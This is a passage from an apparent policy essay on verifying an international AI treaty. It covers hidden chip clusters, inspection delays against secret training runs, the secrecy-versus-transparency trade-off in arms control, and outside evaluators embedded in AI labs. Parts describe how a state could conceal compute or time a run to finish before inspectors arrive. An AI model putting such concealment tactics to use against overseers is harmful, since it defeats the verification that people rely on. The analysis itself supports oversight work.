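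That would prove that the state hid a cluster of chips, but it might not prove that it trained a model. The reference case's rules cover only training runs, so the inspectors could leave with strong suspicions but no proven violation. The treaty should also require states to declare every large cluster, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Hardware takes much longer to hide than software. To remove 10,000 chips in five days, the host would have to take out about ten eight-chip servers an hour, day and night, while the other side monitored the roads by satellite.

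AI Frontiers proposes much wider access, called whole-lab inspection. Inspectors would work inside the rival's AI companies, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs and code, with AI agents to help them search. They could then enforce rules that chips cannot check, such as a ban on using AI to design better AI without human supervision. They would also see most of the companies' secrets. The inspectors would still be reading records that those companies had produced, so commitments would be useful there too.

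### Reaching a finding in time

Finally, the treaty body has to decide whether the state complied, whether it broke the treaty, or whether the question remains open. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated responses, such as more inspections or suspended access to markets. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve the use of any verification tool that can also be used to punish, for example by switching chips off.

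The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection schedule would often be too slow to catch a secret training run in progress. Notice, access and inspection can take eight and a half days, and the final report may take another 30. A secret run on 100 chips lasts 116 days, so somebody would have to request the inspection by about day 77 for the report to arrive before the run ended. A run on 10,000 chips lasts 28 hours and would be over before the inspectors landed. Daley writes that finding a run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to be a warning.

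A treaty could shorten the delay at declared sites by requiring the state to switch off a suspect server as soon as a mismatch repeats and keep it off until inspectors have examined it. Switching off 13 servers would remove about 0.1% of this data centre's capacity, a small loss if the state is innocent. A similar rule would not help at an undeclared site, because the treaty body would not know which machines to stop.

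### Why more assurance can expose more secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Any deal has to be transparent enough to deter the first state from cheating, but secure enough that the second state does not learn how to defeat the first.

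They derive an exact condition for a deal without inspectors, in which the second state relies on its own intelligence. Leaving out a factor for how much states discount the future, it is

[s + t × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that intelligence detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the total value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what the first state gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of trying.

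Suppose s is 10%, R is 10, G is 40 and c is 0.5. The right side is 3.5 and the left side is 1 + 9t, so t must be at least 28%. Intelligence that detects 10% of attempts is not enough. Inspectors might raise the figure to 50%, but they would also see how the state defends its bases. If that knowledge would help the rival in a war, the state may prefer no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. They conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of the time limited large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor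 from outside.

Daley applies the argument to a treaty almost identical to the reference case. Inspectors who check chips and networks could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a series of summary attestations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Daley fears a cycle in which a state restricts its data for this reason, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

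The regime described so far would produce such data. The other government can use a log of 14 broken chips a day to work out how reliable the hardware is, and a cluster of restarts may mark the start of a new training run.

An article in Lawfare argues that a state can prove a narrow claim without showing the data behind it, and designers of verification tools make the same argument. Amodo proposes that the parties define a short list of claims that outsiders can check, while weights, training data, customer data, test sets and unrelated infrastructure details stay hidden.

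This works well for the content of a model but less well for the number and timing of reports, which can be revealing even if each report contains little. A state might also run the agreed program in a TEE, but inspectors have to enter the building only because TEEs are in doubt. The treaty body could reduce the leak by keeping the daily reports to itself and giving each government only a monthly total, but both governments would then have to trust it with more.

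Daley accepts part of the reply and asks for "filterability", which means that the system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley says that whether this can work for a whole treaty against a state is conjecture.

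AI Frontiers argues instead that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and states can bribe insiders or break into networks. The argument is more persuasive for research ideas than for military sites. It also does little to reassure the leading country, which has the most to lose from opening its laboratories. If its leaders expect to stay ahead, they may not want monitoring on any terms.

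### Assessors who work by invitation

Two AI companies have begun to let outsiders look much more closely at their work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR can see such material and publish its conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

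Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, without revealing what it removed.

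In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The rule on redactions would suit a treaty. After managed access, inspectors could state what share of a site the host had shielded and whether they found its reasons convincing. Other governments could then judge the host's cooperation without learning its secrets.

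However, the companies' willingness to admit assessors is weak evidence that a state would admit inspectors. Both companies chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them, and neither has much reason to fear that METR will build a rival model or pass information to a foreign army. Panda distinguishes arms control, in which states verify each other's compliance with an agreement, from the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Embedded assessors are even further from arms control, because their access depends on a company's consent and involves no commitment between states. Still, if Anthropic agreed to stage an undeclared training run on its own chips, METR could measure how long a resident inspector takes to notice it, which treaty designers need to know.
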